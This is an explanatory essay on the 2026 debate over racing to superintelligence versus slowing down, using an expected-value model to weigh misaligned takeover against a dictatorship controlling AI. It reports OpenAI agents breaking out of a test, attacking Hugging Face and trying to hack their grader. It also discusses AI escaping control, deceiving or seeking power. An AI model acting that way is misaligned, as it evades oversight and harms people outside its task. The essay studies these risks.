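# Race or slow down? Weighing a Chinese-controlled superintelligence against misaligned AI

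## What do the two camps agree on, and which two dangers divide them?

The dispute over whether to race toward superintelligence or slow its development moved to the center of American politics in September 2026. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all economically relevant domains. Nobody has built it yet, but many of the people who build AI, and many of those who want them to stop, expect it within years. Some want the United States to get there first, while others want everyone to slow down or stop.

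In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. He wrote that AI had begun to drive the development of its own next generation. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him within hours, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

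President Donald Trump responded the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said that winning would help address the risks, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He was open to guardrails of some kind, as was House Speaker Mike Johnson, provided the country kept its edge over China. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, called Amodei's moves "pretty sensible", as The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’* reported. But David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, suspected an attempt to use regulation to shut out newer competitors. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes his retort that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission.

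A third group thought Amodei had asked for too little. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wanted governments to ban the technology at once rather than wait for another warning. The Chinese reaction was hostile for a different reason. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, saw Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

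### The forecast they share

The more careful advocates on both sides accept a forecast with three parts, the first of which is that time is short. Amodei hoped that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which suggests he didn't think those levels were decades away. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic days earlier, said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to slow AI development much more sharply than Amodei does. His *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) treats a two-month delay in the full automation of AI research as worth having.

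They also agree that AI will speed up AI research. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, because AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a range. At one end, companies use models to write data-filtering code or to make chips do arithmetic more efficiently, as they have for years. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervening or understanding. Amodei says that AI cannot yet do the latter but may be able to soon. If he is right, a small head start could grow quickly, and so could an undetected mistake.

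The last part of the forecast is that whoever controls the result will hold very great power. Trump more or less says so in his slogan. Amodei puts it in military terms. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports his view that an agreement with China must be either verifiable or narrow enough that a country that cheated would not gain an existential military advantage.

The danger of a Chinese lead is the least secure part of the case for racing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, grants that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds this danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also count. He also asks why, if AI did become strong enough to outweigh those factors, we should assume that the United States would still control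 it. The second question is harder for advocates of racing, because the more powerful they think AI will be, the less they can assume it will obey.

Not everyone who quarreled in September shares the forecast. Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, that the robots were not going to take over the world, and Huang has called the risks overblown. An editorial in Mint argued that capability does not give AI power, because humans can still determine what it may decide. People who think this way may want to beat China for ordinary commercial and military reasons, but they do not expect a runaway superintelligence, so only those who take both possibilities seriously have to weigh it against a Chinese-controlled one.

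### Two dangers, and a lead

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. The Hugging Face agents were misaligned in this sense because they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them, though they did little damage. A misaligned takeover is a far larger event, in which a misaligned superintelligence escapes human control and takes power from humanity. Humanity might go extinct, or people might survive but no longer decide anything important.

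Authoritarian capture means that a dictatorship controls a superintelligence and uses it to hold lasting power. Most speakers have the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in mind, but the worry can be broader. Kumari reports that Altman fears both losing control of AI and too much power ending up with one person or company. The second could happen in the United States as well as in China.

The two dangers largely exclude each other, because a dictator can capture a superintelligence only if it does what he wants. Authoritarian capture therefore presupposes that somebody has solved the problem of control, at least for the dictator's purposes. If the CCP built a misaligned superintelligence, the result would be a misaligned takeover that started in China. Racing to prevent a Chinese superintelligence therefore addresses both dangers if one thinks Chinese developers would be more careless than American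 ones, but only authoritarian capture if one thinks the two equally careless.

Amodei writes that if companies like his don't build AI, it may end up "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and that if they hurry, they are being reckless. Hardly anyone in the dispute thinks either is good. They disagree about which danger is more likely, which is worse, and how much any policy can do about either.

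Much also depends on how far one country's AI is ahead of its rival's, and this lead looks very different when measured in months than in computing power. Mint cites a Mozilla report that puts the best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, only 4.4 months behind the top proprietary American ones. Many of these open-weight models are Chinese, but the comparison leaves out any models that Chinese companies keep private. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI. The Korea Times opinion piece *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) gives the United States roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. Even the smaller ratio suggests a more durable advantage than 4.4 months does, because a country that slows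 down directly uses up a lead measured in months but can keep its chips.

### Four policies

Racing means the United States, or the democracies together, trying to reach superintelligence first and refusing to give up the lead. Racers can still accept some safety measures, as Trump and Johnson both do. The difference between the two camps shows only when a safety measure would mean losing the lead, because a racer then drops the measure.

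Few people recommend a unilateral slowdown, in which one country slows while its rival does not, as a lasting policy. AI companies face a similar problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that progress may soon require a slowdown that no single lab can risk starting alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stop. Governments face the same dilemma if the prize is as large as the shared forecast implies and neither can see what the other is doing.

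A slowdown coordinated among democracies removes part of that pressure, because American and allied companies slow together. This is the second step of Amodei's plan, which begins with outside evaluators inside each company and ends with an attempt at global coordination. China remains outside the second step, so the slowdown can't safely exceed the American lead. Kumari reports that Amodei concedes this, saying that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects could move ahead and create a significant national security risk. He would also widen the lead by keeping advanced chips and the machines that make them out of Chinese hands, to slow China more than the American companies.

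In a mutual slowdown, the rivals agree to slow or stop together. The Korea Times piece favors this and calls for verification against covert development, independent tests of dangerous capabilities, and shared monitoring of incidents. It cites as a precedent the November 2024 agreement between Washington and Beijing not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. The precedent is weak because keeping a human in charge of nuclear weapons requires little sacrifice from either government, while a broad limit on the pace of AI would require both to give up what they most want from it. Amodei expects the incentive to defect from such a limit to be enormous.

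Speakers use "slowing down" to mean almost anything between these policies and a ban. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for the slowdown itself. Amodei did ask for one in September, but added that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by hard negotiation toward an international deal. If the talks fail and the CCP seems determined to race regardless, he would resume, as slowly as he could without losing to China. Miotti wants a ban.

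The word "fast" can also mislead. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that opponents of the July statement want AI to go fast, but that their "fast" is not very fast by the signatories' standards. The signatories mostly want AI to go at least as quickly as the opponents do, but without the sudden acceleration that would follow if AI took over AI research. Mowshowitz quotes a comparison by Daniel Eth, in which pausing means stepping on the brakes and pacing means declining to bolt a rocket engine to a car already doing 65 miles an hour. On this reading, the two sides disagree partly about whether that acceleration is coming, and people who don't expect it will hear a request to avoid it as a request to slow down.

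### From "caution" and "competition" to 2026

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, drew this contrast before the current dispute, in a September 14, 2021 post on his blog, Cold Takes. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky (2021) distinguished two "frames" for thinking about a technology that could automate scientific and technological progress. The "competition" frame focuses on who gets it first, and therefore on whether the leading governments are authoritarian. The "caution" frame focuses on how the world gets there, with the worst outcomes coming from haste. Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI as the worst transition, followed by a violent scramble among powers that already have the technology, which could permanently entrench a totalitarian regime. He adds in a note that the order is not absolute, since power might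 go to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

The frames do not match the two dangers exactly, because permanent dictatorship also appears in Karnofsky's caution frame, as something that racing may bring about. He also saw that a cautious person might favor haste, to give one country a long enough lead that it could slow down later. He put serious weight on both frames but feared that people would adopt the competition frame too readily, because they find it more stirring to help good guys beat bad guys than to avoid a sloppy accident.

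In 2023 an open letter, signed by Musk among others, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Amodei and Altman did not sign, and Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, became the best-known advocate of treating AI as a competition. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) urged the United States to keep a clear lead over China on the way to superintelligence.

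By the end of 2026 some positions had become hard to assign to either camp. Amodei's proposals put him in the slowdown camp, but he shares the race camp's central fear. Lifland quotes his second "Pacing the Frontier" essay, published on November 30, as calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states must not build AI first. Mowshowitz (as thezvi) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence in the hope of setting a good example on the way.

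### What a crux is

A belief is a crux for someone if changing it would change their conclusion. For example, someone might want to race and think that alignment, the task of making AI pursue the aims its makers intend, will be easy. The ease of alignment is a crux for her if she would give up racing on learning that it was hard. It is not a crux if she would race anyway because she thinks China will build superintelligence regardless.

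Karnofsky thought the main question dividing his two frames was how hard alignment is. He cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5 percent to above 95 percent.

Amodei says his position depends on his belief that AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland disagrees with him about how long this will take. He thinks that knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence will take many years rather than one or two, far longer than the American lead allows. He therefore wants a deal with China, while Amodei hopes to manage largely without one. Lifland's conclusion would change if the CCP refused to bargain.

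An estimate of "the risk from AI" cannot by itself be a crux of this sort. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that the size of the risk depends on what people choose to do, and rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. Someone who puts the chance of a misaligned takeover at 30 percent may still prefer to race if they think slowing down would only lower it to 29 percent.

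## How can the same forecast lead to opposite policies?

Two people can expect superintelligence in the same year, agree on how likely each danger is under each policy, and still want opposite policies because they disagree about how bad a dictator's superintelligence would be. The short calculation below shows how this happens and why a single figure for "the risk from AI" does little to settle which policy is better. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers are illustrations chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

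### Three quantities and one formula

Let m be the probability of a misaligned takeover under a given policy. If no takeover happens, somebody controls the superintelligence, and a is the probability that a dictatorship does. Since a covers only the cases without a takeover, the two dangers don't overlap.

The last quantity, v, is the value of authoritarian capture on a scale where a misaligned takeover is worth 0 and superintelligence under accountable control is worth 1. A person whose v is 0.5 would be indifferent between certain capture and a coin toss between the other two outcomes. Someone who thinks capture is as bad as takeover has a v of 0, and someone who thinks it is worse has a negative v. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", taken literally, expresses a negative v. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes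 a warning that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because they could not accept falling behind a rival.

Under any policy, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 1 − m. If the world does avoid one, the future is worth 1 with probability 1 − a and v with probability a, which averages out at 1 − a(1 − v). A takeover adds nothing to the total because it is worth 0. So:

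value of a policy = (1 − m) × (1 − a(1 − v))

Now suppose the United States slows down alone. It gains time to work on alignment, so m falls from 20% to 10%, but China catches up, so a rises from 10% to 30%.

| v | Racing | Slowing | Better policy | Slowing wins if it brings m below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.720 | 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.630 | Racing | no value is low enough |
| 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.760 | 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 | Nearly a tie | 10.6% |
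| 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784 | 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.846 | Slowing | 16.6% |

In the top row, for a person who thinks capture is as bad as takeover, slowing would be the worse choice even if it eliminated the risk of takeover, because 1 × 0.70 is still less than 0.72.

Out of a hundred futures in which the United States races, 20 end in takeover, 8 in capture and 72 under accountable control. Out of a hundred in which it slows, 10 end in takeover, 27 in capture and 63 under accountable control. Slowing therefore leads to 10 fewer takeovers, 19 more captures and 9 fewer futures under accountable control. It is the better policy if 19 captures are worth more than 9 futures under accountable control, that is, if v is greater than 9/19, or about 0.47. Of two people who accept all four probabilities, one who puts v at 0.3 will favor racing and one who puts it at 0.6 will favor slowing.

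They can also favor opposite policies while agreeing on v. If both put v at 0.5, but one thinks slowing would reduce m only to 15%, that person gets 0.72 for slowing and 0.76 for racing, and so favors racing.

### Why the change in a risk matters more than its size

Dividing one policy's value by the other's gives the general condition. Slowing beats racing when

(1 − m_slow)/(1 − m_race) > (1 − a_race(1 − v))/(1 − a_slow(1 − v))

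The left side is the factor by which slowing down raises the chance of avoiding a takeover, and the right side is the factor by which it worsens what follows if there is no takeover. In the middle row of the table, these factors are 1.125 and about 1.118, which is why that row is nearly a tie.

If slowing doesn't change m, the left side is exactly 1. The right side is greater than 1 whenever slowing raises a and v is below 1, so racing wins whether m is 1% or 90%. If slowing lowers m even slightly without changing a, slowing wins whether a is 1% or 90%, as long as the future without a takeover is worth more than a takeover. With a v of −1 and an a of 60%, it would be worth less, and letting the AI take over would score higher in the formula.

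The blog post *Pausing AI Is Positive Expected Value* contains a calculation of the second kind. It compares building superintelligence in 2034, with a 50% chance that it goes well, to waiting until 2100 for a 70% chance. It values success at a hundred million times the harm of failure, so the result depends almost entirely on the chance of success, and waiting wins by seven to five. The calculation leaves out rivals, which amounts to setting *a* to zero under both policies. If waiting raised *a* from zero to more than about 29%, a person with a *v* of 0 would prefer to build in 2034.

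The author also counts a delay of 66 years as trivial beside the whole future, but individuals may not. A commenter on another post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, observes that for a person in power, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. None of m, a and v captures that motive.

The level of a risk still matters, because no policy can remove more risk than there is. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. If m is 0.1%, removing it entirely improves the chance of avoiding takeover by about a tenth of a percent. At a v of 0.5, that would not justify raising a by even one percentage point. If m is 25%, removing it improves the chance by a third, which could justify a much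 larger increase in a.

At the other extreme, a very high m makes small cuts valuable. Suppose v is 0.5 and slowing raises a from 10% to 30%, as before. If slowing also lowers m from 98% to 97%, the chance of avoiding a takeover rises by half, from 2% to 3%, and slowing scores 0.0255 to racing's 0.019. If it lowers m from 20% to 19%, that chance rises by only about 1% in relative terms, and racing scores 0.76 to slowing's 0.69. Slowing must cut m by more than nine points to be the better choice when m starts at 20%, but by only about a quarter of a point when m starts at 98%. So someone who thinks a takeover is almost certain can accept a large rise in a for a small cut in m. The cut from 98% to 97% would still justify slowing if a rose to 70%, but not if it rose to 80%.

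### A rival's system can escape too

In the worked example, American caution halves the risk of takeover for the whole world. This is a strong assumption, because m covers every country's systems. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, contrasts an uncontrolled superintelligence, which threatens its developer as well as its rivals, with a missile or warhead, which mainly harms the enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between two states, where a state that pauses while the other races is still harmed if the racing state's system escapes.

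Suppose that the first superintelligence settles the matter and that China gets there first 10% of the time if America races and 30% of the time if America slows. The original figures for m and a follow if the winner's system, Chinese or American, escapes 20% of the time under racing and 10% under slowing. But more care by American developers wouldn't necessarily make the Chinese system safer. If the Chinese risk stays at 20%, an American slowdown lowers m only to 13%, and the break-even v rises from 0.47 to 0.56. If the Chinese risk is 40% whatever America does, slowing lowers m from 22% to 19% and is better only if v exceeds 0.75. Above a Chinese risk of 55%, slowing raises m because it makes the more dangerous developer more likely to win, and racing is better at every v up to 1.

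These figures are illustrations too, and they depend on the assumption that the first system ends the contest. Roussel and colleagues also assume this but concede that the loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence, which could escape as well. In that case, a careless Chinese project would add to m even if America won.

Rendall and colleagues call this situation a form of the "unilateralist's curse", meaning that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for everyone. But no state has an interest in its rivals losing control, they argue, so whoever solves alignment should share the solution, as the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology that prevents unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. This advice is sensible for most readers, but it depends on v. A Chinese system that obeys its makers gives the CCP a superintelligence, so sharing the solution turns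 some takeovers into captures. Anyone who thinks capture is worse than takeover has an interest in the rival losing control and would keep the solution secret.

Slowing can also raise m at home. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) imagines that a frightening accident persuades people to stop AI research and funding disappears, but powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself. By then, human understanding has fallen behind and the available oversight methods are out of date. He compares this with nuclear power, where one might argue that the retreat after Chernobyl and other accidents left the world relying on older, less safe reactors. The scenario is speculative and concerns an attempted ban that fails, so it does not count against a slowdown that uses the time gained for safety research.

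### Can anyone know these numbers?

The most damaging objection to all this is that the inputs may be guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compares AI with dangers that have usable probabilities. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes by similar drivers. Scientists estimate the risk of a giant asteroid from the frequency of small ones, because they can model how frequency falls with size. There are no past cases of losing control of a superintelligence and no such model, so estimates rest on personal judgment, which varies enormously even among people who have thought hard about the question. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%.

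A good track record also can't show whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that one forecaster was better than another who was equally good except that they never gave a probability below 1%.

Even someone who knows nothing about the prospects for surviving AI can reach very different probabilities of destruction, depending on how they model the routes to survival. Grossi examines a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which humanity survives if any one of four things happens: AI progress hits a technical limit, people ban the research, the systems turn out to be aligned, or people detect and disable the dangerous ones. Someone with no idea about any of these might give each an even chance of happening if the ones before it fail, which makes the probability of destruction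 6.25%. But some ways of overseeing AI depend on having aligned AI, and a ban is a crude kind of oversight. Once Grossi allows for this overlap, the figure rises to 10.4%. If one instead adds to the original model four routes to survival that nobody has thought of yet, each with an even chance, the figure drops to 0.39%.

Lohn would replace the single probability with two figures, Belief and Plausibility. Suppose a die has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. Belief in a star is one in six, because one face shows a star, and Plausibility is four in six, because the hidden faces could have stars too. The gap between the two figures measures ignorance. An expert who says 25% may have strong evidence on both sides, or may have very little evidence, a quarter of which favors the outcome. Policymakers should want to know which is the case. But when ignorance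 is nearly total, both policies look plausible and the two figures give no reason to prefer either.

The objection is stronger against this comparison than against most uses of such probabilities, because the formula needs four of them, two for each policy, and the result depends on the differences between them. Nobody has ever observed a country slowing down on the way to superintelligence. At a v of 0.5, the formula favors the other policy if slowing down brings m to 11% instead of 10%, and no forecaster could claim that much precision.

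The calculation can still be useful. At a v of 0.8, slowing down is the better choice for any m below 16.6%, so even a large error in the estimate of m would not change the recommendation. The formula can show which errors matter. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that probabilities make people accountable, since others can check who predicted AI progress well. That helps with the intermediate steps, though nobody will ever score the final forecast. Not knowing m is no more a reason to race than to slow down. A government that refuses to weigh the two dangers will still either race or slow down, and if it accepts the probabilities in the table and races, it has in effect put v below 0.47.

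Published models of this kind, each using its own numbers, reach different conclusions. *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* favors racing, a result that surprised its author, whereas Roussel and colleagues find conditions in which self-interest favors a moratorium.

### Outcomes that nobody can undo

Some people object to averaging over outcomes at all when one of them is permanent. The precautionary principle, in its usual form, holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious or irreversible harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the legal argument that the existential threat from AI could, in theory, call for precautionary regulation because it is a risk whose very existence scientists dispute. Cappelen and his co-authors shift the burden of proof in another way, by first assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity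 and then asking what might prevent that. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) welcomes their approach.

If AI takeover were the only danger, precaution would favor slowing down. But a dictatorship with a superintelligence might be just as permanent, so a rule that forbids any gamble with an irreversible loss forbids both racing and slowing down. Choosing between them requires deciding that one loss matters more or that one gamble is smaller, which amounts to estimating v, m and a.

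A better version of the objection is that the formula compares two policies as if a government picked one and kept to it. In practice a country that slows down can speed up again, but one that has lost control of a superintelligence cannot go back and slow down. The formula omits the value of being able to change course, which Lifland's plan to pause, negotiate and resume if the talks fail makes use of. But speeding up again may come too late once a rival has overtaken, so a short slowdown preserves this option better when the country starts with a long lead.

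### Rivals who respond

In the formula, m and a are the values after everyone has reacted, which people often forget when they fill in the numbers. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, breaks the case for racing into four claims: an AI that gives one superpower a decisive advantage is possible; it would be good for the United States to have it first; the United States can build it soon enough to justify the investment; and trying to build it remains the best policy even after China responds. The first three do not establish the fourth, because a policy that looks good in isolation can turn out badly once others react to it. The Manhattan Project, for example, spurred the Soviet Union to build its own bomb.

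Rendall and colleagues think that this could happen again. They see little sign in China's public conduct that it is racing to superintelligence, and they fear that American talk of a race will persuade it to start. If they are right, racing raises both m and a. They necessarily have little evidence about what China does in secret. They also warn of war, which the formula leaves out. If racing, but not slowing, brought a 5% chance of a war as bad as a takeover, the value of racing in the middle row of the table would drop from 0.76 to 0.72, turning a near tie into a clear win for slowing. If v were 0, the chance of war would have to exceed 12.5% to have the same effect.

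Each side's reactions to the other can also make slowing look better than the table suggests. The race is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* tests this by asking what a country gains from building superintelligence after its rival has agreed to stop. The country wins if its system is aligned and causes doom if not. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, compared with nobody building anything, then building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of doom is below 10%. Above 10%, the best reply to a pause is to pause, and the best reply to racing is still to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate. The 10% threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, because nobody loses while both sides pause.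 Fear of losing matters only if one side doubts that the other will keep pausing.

We can include that doubt in the calculation as a probability. Suppose that if China slows down too, m falls to 10% and a stays at 10%. For someone with a v of 0, a mutual slowdown is worth 0.81, against 0.72 for racing and 0.63 for slowing alone. If America has to commit before it knows China's answer, slowing has the higher expected value for that person when the chance that China follows is above 50%. For someone with a v of −1, the chance would have to be above about 78%.

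## What weights do advocates of racing give to the two dangers?

Prominent advocates of racing have seldom put numbers on these quantities. The few probabilities they have stated are for AI disaster in general, and none of the essays and speeches below compares one with a probability of a Chinese win. Advocates do rank the dangers, describe how bad a Chinese win would be, and predict what China would do, which is enough to distinguish three reasons for racing. Some think m is small. Others think m is large but expect a lead over China to make caution possible. Still others think a Chinese win would be so bad that m hardly matters.

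### Takeover is unlikely

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the simplest case for racing in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that evolution made living things fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it would have no reason to want to kill anyone. He considers Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk and urges American companies to build as fast as they can. He gives no numbers, but his m must be close to zero, so even a slight rise in a would make racing the better policy.

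Trump has gone further. When reporters asked him on September 10, 2026 whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he answered "No, I don't have any" (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, Bloomberg). He worried that the country would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win. *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (Financial Express, 2026) reported that four days later he told Huang by telephone that the warnings were a hoax. Taken literally, his m is zero. But between the two remarks he told the reporters in Ireland that winning would help address the risks, which implies that there are some. AI stocks fell worldwide on the day of the call, so he may have been addressing investors and voters more than giving an estimate.

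Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more careful argument for a small m in August 2021, three years before *Situational Awareness*, when he reviewed a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith then put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) called it substantially less likely than that. He argued that a misaligned system would appear in a world full of other advanced AIs that could hold it in check, much as nations and companies check each other now. His example of a powerful misaligned agent was China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and which competition had so far contained. If a rogue system wreaked havoc, the US Navy could intercept chip shipments, and missiles could destroy the system's data centers. He thought doom would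 require either many AI systems deceiving people together over a long period or a "foom", a sudden leap by one system far beyond all the others.

Carlsmith replied in marginal comments that AI systems could check each other and still leave humanity with no power. Humans compete with one another, and this does not make chimpanzees better off. He also saw an obvious reason why alignment failures might happen together: if nobody has worked out how to align such systems, every developer will build a misaligned one. Using one misaligned system to fight another requires some way to control the first, and the more its owners want it to win, the more resources they will give it.

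Aschenbrenner's own later views weaken the argument at least as much. By 2024 he was predicting an intelligence explosion that would take AI from roughly human level to vastly superhuman, perhaps in less than a year. He imagined a few enormous projects rather than somebody in a garage, but this was still much closer to the foom of 2021 than his earlier gradual scenario was, in which he had expected rivals to correct each other. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the period "incredibly hairy" for alignment. He had also stopped believing that competition would contain China. But if a Chinese system with a short head start could overwhelm every rival, a misaligned American system with the same head start could too. His reasons for fearing a Chinese lead therefore undermine his best reason for thinking takeover unlikely.

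He also offers an answer to Andreessen. He told Patel that an AI trained to make money over long periods might learn to lie, commit fraud or seek power simply because these things work, even without an evolved will to live. He still believed the problem was solvable, and he had reportedly put the chance of doom at 5% the year before.

Whether 5% is small enough to justify racing depends on v, or how much better someone thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be than one nobody controls. Suppose again that slowing alone raises a from 10% to 30%, and that it removes the risk of takeover completely, the most it could do. If v is 0, racing is better as long as m under racing is below 22%. The limit falls to about 10.5% if v is 0.5 and about 4% if v is 0.8. Andreessen's near-zero figure is below all three limits. A person who puts m at 5% should race if v is 0.5, but should slow down if v is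 0.8 and slowing really would remove the risk.

### A lead makes caution affordable

Aschenbrenner's best-known argument does not depend on a small m. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he first argues that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition's technology was twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition won the ground war in a hundred hours, and 292 of its troops died, compared with at least 20,000 Iraqis. He thinks a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence could give a comparable advantage, because AI would compress decades of military research into a few years. He argues that China could build superintelligence first by adding power plants and computing clusters faster than the United States and by stealing the algorithms, or even the finished model.

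The argument then ties safety to the size of the lead. If the United States is only two months ahead, it has no margin and will rush through the intelligence explosion for fear that China is doing the same. If it is two years ahead, it can "cash in" part of the lead. It could delay for six months at a critical moment or move a large share of its computing power from making AI stronger to making it safe. Once everyone can see that the United States will win, it offers China a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference in return for accepting limits on proliferation and common safety rules.

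Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty before that point "fanciful". He argued to Patel that cheating would be easy, and drew a comparison with nuclear arms control. When the superpowers cut their arsenals from about 60,000 warheads to about 10,000, a country that secretly built another 10,000 would have gained very little, because each side could still destroy the other. If both had agreed on zero, a single secret bomb would have upset the balance. He thinks an agreement to go slowly on the brink of superintelligence is like an agreement on zero, since a three-month head start might be enough to win outright. Patel objected that data centers are visible from space and that a cruise missile could destroy one. Aschenbrenner agreed that they were vulnerable but found this alarming, because a country about to lose would be tempted to strike first.

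He gives no figure for a or v. He fears that a dictator with obedient robot police and soldiers could never be overthrown, and he writes that if the democracies lose, "we risk it all". But he allows that the CCP might behave responsibly abroad, and the deal he proposes would leave it in charge of China, so he can hardly think that Communist rule of China is by itself as bad as a misaligned takeover. He would do almost anything to avoid a CCP that holds decisive power over everyone else, but he does not say whether that would be worse than losing control of AI. In the same chapter he describes a third danger, the new means of mass death that AI would help people invent, as the greatest existential risk from a historical perspective.

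In terms of the formula, this argument holds that a lead lowers both m and a. Suppose, for illustration, that a comfortable lead means an m of 10% and an a of 10%, and a close race means an m of 20% and an a of 30%. With a v of 0, the comfortable lead is worth 0.81 and the close race 0.56. With a v of 0.8, they are worth 0.88 and 0.75. The lead is worth more at every v up to 1, so somebody who accepts these premises doesn't have to decide which danger is worse. That makes the argument attractive to people who fear both, but it depends entirely on the factual claim that trying to get ahead produces a lead and that somebody then uses the lead to proceed cautiously.

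Amodei is the clearest example of someone who believes both dangers are real. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy on its own. He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and deny adversaries the chips and machinery they need. The coalition would gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its aims. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* compares "robust military superiority" with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination.

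Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) gives more space to misalignment. He treats it as a real risk but denies that it is inevitable, or that theory alone makes it probable. He also names the CCP as the government he worries about most. He argues that stopping or substantially slowing AI is untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. But he thinks that if export controls on chips held those countries back for a few years, the democracies could build more carefully and still win comfortably.

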